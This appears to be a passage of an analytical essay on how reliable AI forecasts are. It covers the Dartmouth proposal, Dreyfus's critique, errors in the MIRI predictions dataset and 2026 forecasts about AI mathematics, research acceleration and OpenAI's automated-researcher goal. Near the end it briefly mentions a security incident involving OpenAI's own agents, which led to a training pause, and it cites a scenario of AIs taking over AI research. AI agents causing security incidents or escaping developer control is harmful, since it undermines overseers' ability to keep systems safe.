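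Their example of insight was the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about how prime numbers are distributed. They dated it to 1885, but Bernhard Riemann proposed it in 1859, as Yates (2026) notes in *AI may have helped solve the most famous problem in maths*. They asked how anyone would predict when somebody will prove the hypothesis. If building an AI is about as hard as proving it, predicted dates for AI need much wider error bars.

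On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, announced that he had proved the Riemann Hypothesis with the company's model Claude. He released 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step of a proof, but no ordinary paper (Williams, *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, 2026). The next day, the people who maintain Lean and its mathematical library, Mathlib, certified the proof in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). They had confirmed that the code proves the right statement and had run it through several independent checkers.

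Forecasters had mostly expected a longer wait for a result of this kind. On the forecasting site Metaculus, isinlor (2020) had asked whether AI would solve the next of the Millennium Prize Problems, seven problems that include the Riemann hypothesis and each carry a million-dollar prize. In late 2025 forecasters gave that a 38% chance. On a related question, the forecast was that an AI working independently would settle one of the problems and have the proof published in a peer-reviewed journal in June 2035. Alpöge's proof doesn't meet this stricter test.

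Specialists were doubtful too. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*, the median expert gave a 20.4% chance that AI would solve one of the problems, or substantially help to, by 2030, and the median superforecaster gave 20.5%. These forecasts haven't failed yet, because the question requires recognition by the Clay Mathematics Institute, which waits at least two years after publication. Dan Mayland, the superforecaster in the interview, gave 40%. His estimate depended most on how seriously to take Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, who had said in early 2025 that his company might be a year and a half from solving one. Mayland therefore had to judge the predictor, which is part of the method. A different company solved one at about the time Hassabis had suggested.

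In September 2026, OpenAI announced that its AI agents had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations for the flow of fluids. The work looks a lot like grind. According to Daily Baltic's *AI helps tackle Millennium Prize problems, but prizes remain unclaimed* (2026), about 10,000 agents worked for 88 hours, at an estimated cost of at least $10 million. The mathematicians who coordinated them did not contribute as subject experts.

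The Riemann proof needed more human guidance. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) summarises a *Quanta Magazine* report of months of repeated, expert-guided work with Claude. According to MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026), Alpöge steered the search from a simpler mathematical setting towards one where two ideas might work together, and he credits Claude with a crucial suggestion late in the argument.

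Money and computing power can now produce some insight, so the distinction is less sharp than it was in 2014. But insight is still hard to predict. Before the Navier–Stokes run, nobody had a good way to tell whether it would need 88 hours or 88 years. Armstrong and colleagues were right to ask for wide error bars, and the proofs of 2026 show that these have to extend towards earlier dates as well as later ones.

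### The Dartmouth proposal

In 1955 four researchers asked for money to bring ten men to Dartmouth College for two months the following summer. They started from the conjecture that "every aspect of learning or any other feature of intelligence" could in principle be described so precisely that a machine could simulate it. The group would try to make machines use language, form abstractions and concepts, solve problems that only humans could then solve, and improve themselves. The organisers expected "a significant advance" on at least one of these goals.

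The Dartmouth organisers were about as expert as anyone available. John McCarthy and Marvin Minsky were mathematicians who had worked on thought processes and neural networks, Nathaniel Rochester had designed IBM's first mass-produced computer, and Claude Shannon had founded information theory. Their plan was also good. It divided intelligence into separate problems, offered simple models of some of them and pointed to earlier successes. The organisers knew that a machine can't just search through every possibility, and that everyday language differs from formal language.

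Armstrong and colleagues try to judge all this by what people knew in 1955, because hindsight makes old mistakes look obvious. They reconstruct the assumptions that could have made the organisers confident, without claiming that the organisers consciously held them:

- Intelligence resembled the problems they had already solved by building simple models and improving them. This is an implicit use of the outside view.
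- Tasks that people find hard are hard for machines too. Computers already did calculations that took a highly skilled person, so there was no obvious reason why understanding an English sentence should be harder.
- Progress in logic and information theory would continue, and the early successes were not just the easy part.
- The brain wastes most of its processing. The IBM 701 had 73,728 bits of memory, about nine kilobytes, so anyone who expected intelligence from such a machine had to believe this.

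None of these was clearly wrong at the time, though a cautious reader could have questioned them all. Philosophers had long pointed out how complicated the mind is. Armstrong and colleagues think the organisers' main mistake was to assume that because they understood a concept informally and could formalise part of it, they could formalise the rest. Using words such as "culture" made it harder to see how much the formal models left out.

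Armstrong, Sotala and Ó hÉigeartaigh call the Dartmouth predictions "very wrong", which is harsh, because the organisers predicted only a significant advance on one problem, a modest and vague goal. Their method calls for finding the most reasonable testable version of a prediction, and by that rule it isn't clear that this prediction failed. McCarthy's own later view is better evidence of failure. Muehlhauser (2016), who studied early AI forecasts for the funder Open Philanthropy, quotes him saying in 2006 that the workshop had not lived up to his expectations because "AI is harder than we thought".

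### Dreyfus's attack

Ten years after the proposal, the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus wrote "Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence" for the RAND Corporation, a research institute. He disparaged the field, as the title suggests, and argued that AI research followed a pattern of early success, grand claims, unexpected difficulties and disappointment. He expected the optimism of 1965 to end in disappointment too.

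He also explained why. Human language is full of ambiguity, and he thought computers couldn't use context to resolve it as people do. People recognise objects through processes they aren't aware of, so they can't write those processes down as instructions. More generally, he thought minds and computers work in very different ways. Armstrong and colleagues call these points "astoundingly prescient" and say that Dreyfus was often right for the right reasons.

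Their chess example is weaker. They credit Dreyfus with seeing that decent chess computers were still a long way off. In 1957 the AI pioneer Herbert Simon had predicted that a computer would be world champion within ten years. It took forty, so Dreyfus was right to doubt him. But in 1967 a program called Mac Hack beat Dreyfus himself.

Dreyfus went too far in his conclusions. He wrote that the boundary of what computers could do might be near, that no direct progress towards intelligent machines was then possible, and that in the long run people would have to think about "non-digital automata". By 2014 digital computers could beat everyone at chess, produce understandable translations and win the quiz show *Jeopardy!*. Dreyfus later said that he had never called such achievements impossible. Armstrong and colleagues disregard this later claim and judge him by the 1965 text, since people tend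 to remember their old predictions as better than they were.

Muehlhauser had expected to side with Dreyfus's critics, because he had low hopes for a philosopher who had written his dissertation on Heidegger. After reading the report, he decided that Dreyfus had been largely correct about the AI of the 1960s, "for roughly the right reasons". AI researchers had hardly replied, and when they did, they often misrepresented him. Muehlhauser's view is useful support for Armstrong and colleagues' verdict, but it isn't fully independent, because he had previously run MIRI, Sotala's institute, and already knew of the verdict. He also gave his impressions without going through the arguments.

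He guesses that he would have found Dreyfus compelling in 1965, but he isn't sure, because he can't read the report without knowing what happened next. He might have assumed that the experts saw a technical flaw he couldn't, been put off by the loose language, or never opened a philosopher's attack on famous computer scientists. He suspects that he could well have believed the optimists after less than 15 hours of study spent mostly talking to them, but would probably have become a sceptic after more than 40.

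### Why the better experts lost

Armstrong and colleagues write that, "by all reasonable measures", the Dartmouth predictions should have been far more reliable than Dreyfus's, but Dreyfus's proved better. People in 1965 had good reasons to reject him, and it would also have been a mistake to believe every confident outsider. Armstrong and colleagues think the computer scientists should have been less certain, admitted that Dreyfus might be partly right, and watched to see whether the pattern of excitement and stalling he described continued.

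The Dartmouth organisers beat Dreyfus on reputation, and they had divided the problem well, but they do badly on feedback, which Armstrong and colleagues consider very important. They had learned a great deal from computers about calculation, but almost nothing about how hard it is to understand a sentence. If the task matters more than the person, as Shanteau found, their forecast deserved little trust, however distinguished they were. Dreyfus had the easier task because he was writing ten years later and could look at what had happened to the field's earlier claims.

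Whether Dreyfus was an outsider is also debatable. Armstrong and colleagues find nothing in his background to suggest expertise on minds. But Muehlhauser traces Dreyfus's arguments to phenomenology, the branch of philosophy that studies experience, including how people perceive and make sense of a situation. He may have been better qualified than the engineers to say what people do when they understand a sentence. The method requires objective grounds for deciding which field is relevant, and in 1965 there weren't any.

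Anyone put off by Dreyfus's name could have heard similar doubts from Shannon, one of the four Dartmouth organisers. In a 1961 discussion that Muehlhauser quotes, Shannon said that machines for recognising patterns or translating languages "may require a different type of computer than any we have today". Dreyfus cited these remarks in his report. This is close to a real version of the test with the Archbishop and the Unabomber, and it suggests that the argument deserved consideration whoever made it.

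Dreyfus is also famous partly because he turned out to be right. Mortimer Taube, a librarian, had attacked AI in a 1961 book, arguing from Gödel's theorem much as Lucas did. Muehlhauser stopped reading after four chapters because Taube never explained why the theorem would stop machines and not brains. Taube and Dreyfus were both outsiders who said the optimists were wrong, but Dreyfus gave better reasons. This lends the method some support, since a reader can find the gap in Taube's argument without considering his credentials.

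### Both verdicts in 2026

Armstrong and colleagues wrote in 2014 that nobody had completed any of the Dartmouth tasks. That is no longer true. In the recent Turing tests, machines used language well enough to pass for people in long typed conversations. Machines also solve problems that were once reserved for humans, including two that mathematicians had failed to solve for generations.

Abstraction is harder to judge, because nobody can look at a machine and see whether it has a concept. The proofs are still strong evidence. The Lean and Mathlib communities expect mathematicians to spend time explaining the "new ideas" in the Riemann proof. Alpöge supplied some of those, but the Navier–Stokes agents had no subject expert to supply theirs.

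For self-improvement, the answer depends on how broadly the term is defined. Programs have improved through their own practice for years. In 2017 DeepMind's AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself and beat the strongest existing program. Language models also do some of the programming and research that goes into their successors, but people still direct that work, so it falls short of a machine redesigning itself unaided.

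The Dartmouth organisers were therefore right about what machines could do, badly wrong about how soon, and only partly right about the method. They hoped to describe each feature of intelligence precisely enough to program it. The engineers who build language models instead describe a learning procedure precisely and let training produce the rest, and they can't fully explain how the resulting model works. The proposal touched on this approach too, listing "neuron nets" among its topics.

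Dreyfus's broad claim was wrong, since all these machines are digital. Muehlhauser offers a narrower reading, in which Dreyfus often used "digital computer" to mean one programmed with the methods of symbolic AI, as other parts of Dreyfus's report make clear. On that reading he did well, because the systems that finally coped with ambiguity and context were not symbolic. But the narrower reading doesn't fit his call for non-digital automata, which is about the machine itself and not how it is programmed.

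Shannon came closer when he imagined a computer in which no single component has a simple, easily described function and groups of components do the work together. This describes a neural network fairly well, except that engineers could simulate the network on digital computers and didn't have to build a new kind.

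## Dates for human-level AI: the data, the error and later forecasts

Jonathan Wang and Brian Potter, two contractors working for MIRI, searched the literature and collected 257 predictions about AI made since 1950, of which 95 gave a date for human-level AI. Armstrong and Sotala analysed those dates in 2012, and the 2014 paper summarises their results as evidence that dated predictions are unreliable.

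### Ninety-five dates

Some predictors gave a year, some gave a range, and a few predicted a partial AI or a superintelligence instead of human-level AI. Armstrong read extracts from the sources and reduced each prediction to a single "median" year. For a range, he took the midpoint, rounded down. If the predictor gave a year a 50% chance, he used that year, and for a collection of expert opinions he used the median expert's date. He left the dates for partial AI and superintelligence unchanged because the collection held about as many of one as of the other.

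Vague phrases gave Armstrong the most trouble. "Within thirty years" could mean a range starting today, with a midpoint of fifteen years, or a deadline thirty years away. He decided case by case which estimate to use. AI Impacts' *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset*, a later revision of the collection, gives the example of two people who expect AI "in about 100 years" and "within about 100 years". They probably agree, but using the midpoint for the second prediction can put their estimates fifty years apart.

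Even without the seven dates after 2100, the standard deviation of the predicted dates was 26 years, and gaps of fifty years between experts were common. Part of this spread arose because the predictions were made in different years. Someone who predicted 1980 in 1960 and someone who predicted 2030 in 2010 both expected to wait twenty years, but their dates are fifty years apart. Most of the predictions came from the last decade or two of the period, however, so there was also a lot of real disagreement.

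Armstrong and Sotala also tested two popular theories about why people choose the dates they do. One is that people always put AI about twenty years away, which is close enough to make the predictor's work seem important but too far off for anyone to prove the predictor wrong soon. Of the 62 predictions they classed as expert, 21 put AI 16 to 25 years ahead, as did 13 of the 33 they classed as non-expert. The statistician I. J. Good made two predictions in this range. According to Muehlhauser, Good guessed in 1962 that an explosion of machine intelligence would come in 1978, 16 years away, and by 1970 he expected an "ultraintelligent machine" around 1994, 24 years away.

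The other theory, known as the Maes–Garreau law, seems to be wrong. It is that people predict that AI will arrive just in time to save them from death. Armstrong and Sotala could estimate the predictor's life expectancy for 55 predictions, and only 12 of the predicted dates fell within five years of the expected death. AI Impacts later found almost no correlation between a predictor's age and the predicted wait (−0.017). If people were timing AI to their own deaths, older predictors should have expected much shorter waits than younger ones.

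### The column that wasn't about experts

The paper's most quoted result, that experts and non-experts made much the same predictions, turned out to be a spreadsheet mistake. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, pointed out that the published data don't record who is an expert. They do record how each predictor arrived at a date, and one of the possible answers is "expert authority". There are 62 predictions with that label and 33 without it, the same numbers as the paper's experts and non-experts.

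As far as Grace could tell, the "expert" label meant that a prediction relied on unexplained expert intuition, whether the predictor's own or someone else's. AI researchers who gave reasons for their dates, such as Marcus Hutter and Ben Goertzel, therefore counted as non-experts. Brad Darrach, a journalist whose 1970 magazine article got Alan Turing's first name wrong, counted as an expert. Kurzweil, Good and three others were in both groups, which made the groups more alike.

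These five people supplied only a little over a tenth of the data, and Grace found only about ten obviously misplaced entries, with another thirty or so doubtful for other reasons. The label is related to expertise, but too weakly to support the finding. Armstrong and colleagues had repeated that finding in 2014, giving standard deviations of 26 years for experts and 27 for non-experts. Those figures compare bare expert opinion with a mixture of everything else, so they can't show whether knowing about AI helps people predict it.

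AI Impacts had meanwhile cleaned the collection by removing duplicates, survey results, repeated predictions by one person within ten years, and entries that weren't about human-level AI. After it added some missing predictions, the collection had 65. AI Impacts also sorted the predictors by occupation, separating "AGI researchers", who work specifically on artificial general intelligence (another name for human-level AI), from other AI researchers. Armstrong used the same groups to replace his faulty comparison.

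| Group | Expected AI in 10–25 years | Expected AI in over 75 years | Median date in predictions since 2000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AGI researchers | 54% | 8% | 2033 |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% | 2051 |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% | 2030 |
| Others | 13% | 50% | 2101 |

The groups do differ, and the most surprising difference is the 18-year gap between AGI researchers and other AI specialists. It comes from only 13 AGI researchers and 16 others, and AI Impacts didn't check whether the AGI researchers had simply made their predictions in earlier years. If the gap is real, the AGI researchers may know more about the problem, or people who expect human-level AI soon may be more likely to work on it. We can't tell from the dates alone which explanation is right.

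Sotala accepted the correction in a post also called *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*. He had coded the data, and a misunderstanding about what the codes meant led to a false conclusion in the paper. He was embarrassed by the mistake but proud that he and Armstrong had published the data, since this was how Grace found it. When some readers took the error to mean that experts might be good at predicting when AI would arrive after all, he replied that the other evidence was unaffected. Experts still disagreed widely, many past predictions had failed, and research on expertise suggested that skill at such predictions would be very hard to develop.

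Sotala is right that these are separate lines of evidence. The research on expertise is the strongest, because it doesn't depend on the collection of predictions. But none of them replaces the paper's lost comparison between experts and non-experts. Experts could be poor at predicting when AI will arrive and still be much better than everyone else, and anyone who has to rely on someone's prediction needs to know whether experts' predictions are better.

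### Why the failures looked typical

By 2012, 15 of the dated predictions had already proved wrong. Armstrong and Sotala plotted how many years ahead these had placed human-level AI. The plot resembled the one for all the predictions, so they suggested that recent predictors were probably making the same mistakes. AI Impacts' *Similarity Between Historical and Contemporary AI Predictions* objects that this comparison is biased, because predictions of near dates fail first.

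A small version of its example shows why. Suppose that in 1980, 1990 and 2000, three people predict when AI will arrive: one says in ten years, one in twenty and one in thirty. By 2005, three of the nine predictions have failed: the ten-year predictions from 1980 and 1990, and the twenty-year prediction from 1980. Two thirds of the failures are ten-year predictions and none are thirty-year ones, although the mix of predictions was the same each time. So if the mix stays the same, failed predictions should tend to be shorter than the whole set. If they instead resemble the whole set, as Armstrong and Sotala found in 2012, later predictors have probably made fewer long predictions than earlier ones did.

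AI Impacts then directly compared predictions from before and after 2000 and found that both groups put human-level AI about equally far in the future. This partly supports the original suspicion, since people who were learning from events might have shortened or lengthened their forecasts. But predicting the same wait each year can be reasonable. Someone who thinks there is a 3% chance of human-level AI arriving in any given year will always give it even odds of arriving within about 23 years, so each year without it makes the predicted date a year later.

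The collection also seems unlikely to represent what people thought. Muehlhauser found that about 70% of the cleaned set came from three narrow groups: the earliest AI scientists, a close circle of futurists who met on mailing lists in the 1990s, and the people the writer Alexander Kruel interviewed in 2011 and 2012. MIRI's contractors may have collected the forecasts that were easiest to find from within MIRI's own social network. People who knew the machine-learning community might have found quite different dates.

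People who expect AI soon are also more likely to write about it, as AI Impacts (2015) argues. The way predictions were recorded could also favour those that said AI would arrive. Kurzweil bet Mitch Kapor that a computer would pass the Turing test by 2029, and the original collection counted Kurzweil's side as a prediction but not Kapor's. Surveys avoid some of this bias because they also reach people with nothing exciting to announce, and their dates tend to be later by less than a decade. The difference may have been larger in the early years. All six public predictions from before 1980 in the cleaned set put AI less than thirty years away, but 42% of the computer scientists in a 1972 survey cited by Muehlhauser thought it would take more than fifty.

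The collection is therefore good evidence that confident people have disagreed about the date by decades, but poor evidence of how well AI researchers as a group can predict it.

### Forecasts that have come due

Grace, AI Impacts and Muehlhauser used this collection, but none applied the rest of the method. More recent forecasting work resembles the method in places. For example, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) reports a trend and then examines how much its conclusion would change if the measurements were badly wrong, the kind of robustness check that Armstrong and colleagues describe for models.

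The trend is in the length of tasks that AI agents can complete with a 50% success rate, measured by how long they take skilled people. This length had doubled about every seven months for six years. Even if the measurements were off by a factor of ten, the trend implied that within a decade agents would do a large share of the software tasks that take people days or weeks. In the 2014 paper's terms, this is a non-causal model.

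It also gives forecasters a number they can check every few months, which they lacked in 2012. Checking soon showed that progress was faster than the trend predicted. *METR Time Horizons*, which discusses an update by METR, an organisation that tests AI models, reports a doubling time of about 3.5 months for newer models. Starting from one-hour tasks, two years of growth would lead to tasks of about 11 hours on the old trend and about 116 hours on the new one.

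Some recent forecasts may also have underestimated how quickly AI would speed up its own development. METR spent 11 weeks at Anthropic in 2026 and estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, writes that this is several months ahead of AI 2027, a 2025 scenario in which AIs take over AI research. He adds that METR's staff hadn't expected much acceleration, and that the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026.

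The comparison with AI 2027, though, assumes that progress on tasks with clear answers is a good guide to progress in research as a whole, because METR's estimate is mainly about such tasks and the scenario is about all research. The estimate is also uncertain. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that it ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how the benchmarks are analysed, and that it falls to 1.4 when models from other companies are included. Greenblatt's figure lies inside that range, so it is too early to say that he was wrong.

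The errors of the last few years have still mostly gone the opposite way from those in the old collection. Forecasters expected the mathematical proofs of 2026 to take longer, and the seven-month trend was too slow. Kurzweil's predictions for 2019 are the main exception, but many of those were about what people would buy and use. The old failures were all too early because, until someone builds human-level AI, only dates that have already passed can be shown wrong. A prediction of 2090 might be far too late, but no one could have shown this in 2012. Forecasts of smaller milestones can be shown wrong in both directions, which makes them a fairer test of whether forecasters lean towards optimism or pessimism.

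Forecasters now get much more feedback than they did, but it is about milestones. Someone who correctly predicts scores on a programming test may or may not be able to predict when a machine will match people across all cognitive tasks. The feedback may also get worse. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, report that the abilities that matter for AI research are becoming harder to measure. This is plausible, because timing a person on a month-long task takes a month.

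### An illustration: an automated researcher by March 2028

In September 2026, OpenAI said that it was "making strong progress" towards an automated AI researcher by March 2028. This claim is a good exercise for the method because it has a date and OpenAI publishes some of the relevant evidence. The analysis that follows illustrates the method and is not a verdict from Armstrong and his colleagues.

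The claim is partly a timeline prediction and partly a plan. It is reasonable to treat it as a prediction, even though a company that misses an aim hasn't, strictly speaking, predicted anything false. The Information reports that when OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, first gave the date in October 2025, he said the company expected to have such systems by then.

The method behind the date is expert judgement. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), the September post, contains many measurements but no model that leads to March 2028. Most of the measurements are from 2026, after Pachocki had named the date, so they can help test the prediction but weren't its basis. Pachocki and his colleagues have relevant expertise and see unreleased models and internal data, but they also work for a company that benefits if people believe them.

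It isn't clear what counts as an automated researcher. OpenAI describes a system that works "under human supervision" to advance AI. Fortune (2026) describes one that could set its own research questions, and Harvey (2025), in *Sam Altman Reveals OpenAI's Plan to Fully Automate AI Researchers by 2028*, describes one that handles entire research projects. A system could easily meet the first description and fail the others. A fair, testable version of the claim might be that by the end of March 2028 OpenAI will have a system that can take a broad goal and, usually without anyone stepping in, choose the questions, run the experiments and produce results that researchers outside the team consider worth building on.

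An earlier target is the reason for including the outside researchers. OpenAI had aimed to have an "automated research intern" by September 2026, and that month it announced that, by its own measurements, it had succeeded. It defined the intern as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. In the same post, OpenAI reported that over half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention. The definition allows for human direction, so the announcement isn't false, but it shows how much a generous definition can help a company meet its target. Kurzweil's marks for his own predictions are also a good reason not to let forecasters grade themselves.

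The largest hidden assumption is that agents that carry out well-defined tasks well will also become good at deciding which tasks are worth doing. OpenAI's data offer little support for this so far. High-level planning was still a minimal share of the text its agents produced by August 2026, though planning takes fewer words than code, so the share may understate how much planning the agents do.

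The prediction also depends on nothing else holding the work back. OpenAI expects that as agents take over the easier work, the tasks they can't do will become the bottleneck, and that computing power may become one too. The date also holds only if the company never has to stop for long. In the summer of 2026, after a security incident involving its own agents, OpenAI paused one kind of training on its latest models for two weeks. As in the counterfactual check, we can easily imagine a slightly different history in which the incident was worse and the pause lasted a year. OpenAI says it will slow down or stop again if it can't make its systems safe enough.

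**Evidence.** The agents are improving quickly. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives the figures from OpenAI's November report:

| Research tasks, by the time a person would need | Completed without human help, March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Two to four hours | 23% | 46% |
| Four to eight hours | 13% | 35% |

If success rates kept rising in a straight line, the rate on the longer tasks would reach about 88% by March 2028, but the rate on the shorter tasks would pass 100%, so the trend can't continue for long. A research project lasts months, so even a perfect score on tasks that fit into a working day would leave most of the prediction untested. The averages also combine very different results. OpenAI estimated success at 79% for monitoring training runs and only 25% for writing the code that runs finished models for users.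 Udinmwen (2026) reports in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that the company still regards people as central to AI development.

METR's findings at Anthropic make an early date more plausible. Its staff tentatively attributed about 80% of the acceleration there to help from AI, and they found no obvious bottleneck that would stop the acceleration in the next year. If OpenAI's agents are helping to build better agents in the same way, progress could be faster than any straight-line extrapolation predicts. However, outsiders can't check much of the reasoning. The evaluators disclose in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence they found most informative, and that much of it had several plausible interpretations.

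Writing code, running experiments and watching for failures look like grind, so forecasts for them could be fairly precise. Choosing a promising question is closer to insight. AI supplied some of the insight in the Navier–Stokes and Riemann proofs, but people had chosen both problems.

The modest version of the claim, a system that does most of the work while people choose the projects, will probably come true by March 2028 if OpenAI doesn't have to stop. There is hardly any evidence for or against the stronger version, which rests almost entirely on Pachocki's judgement. OpenAI could produce evidence well before the deadline by letting agents choose some of its research projects and having outsiders compare the results with those of projects people chose, without being told which were which.
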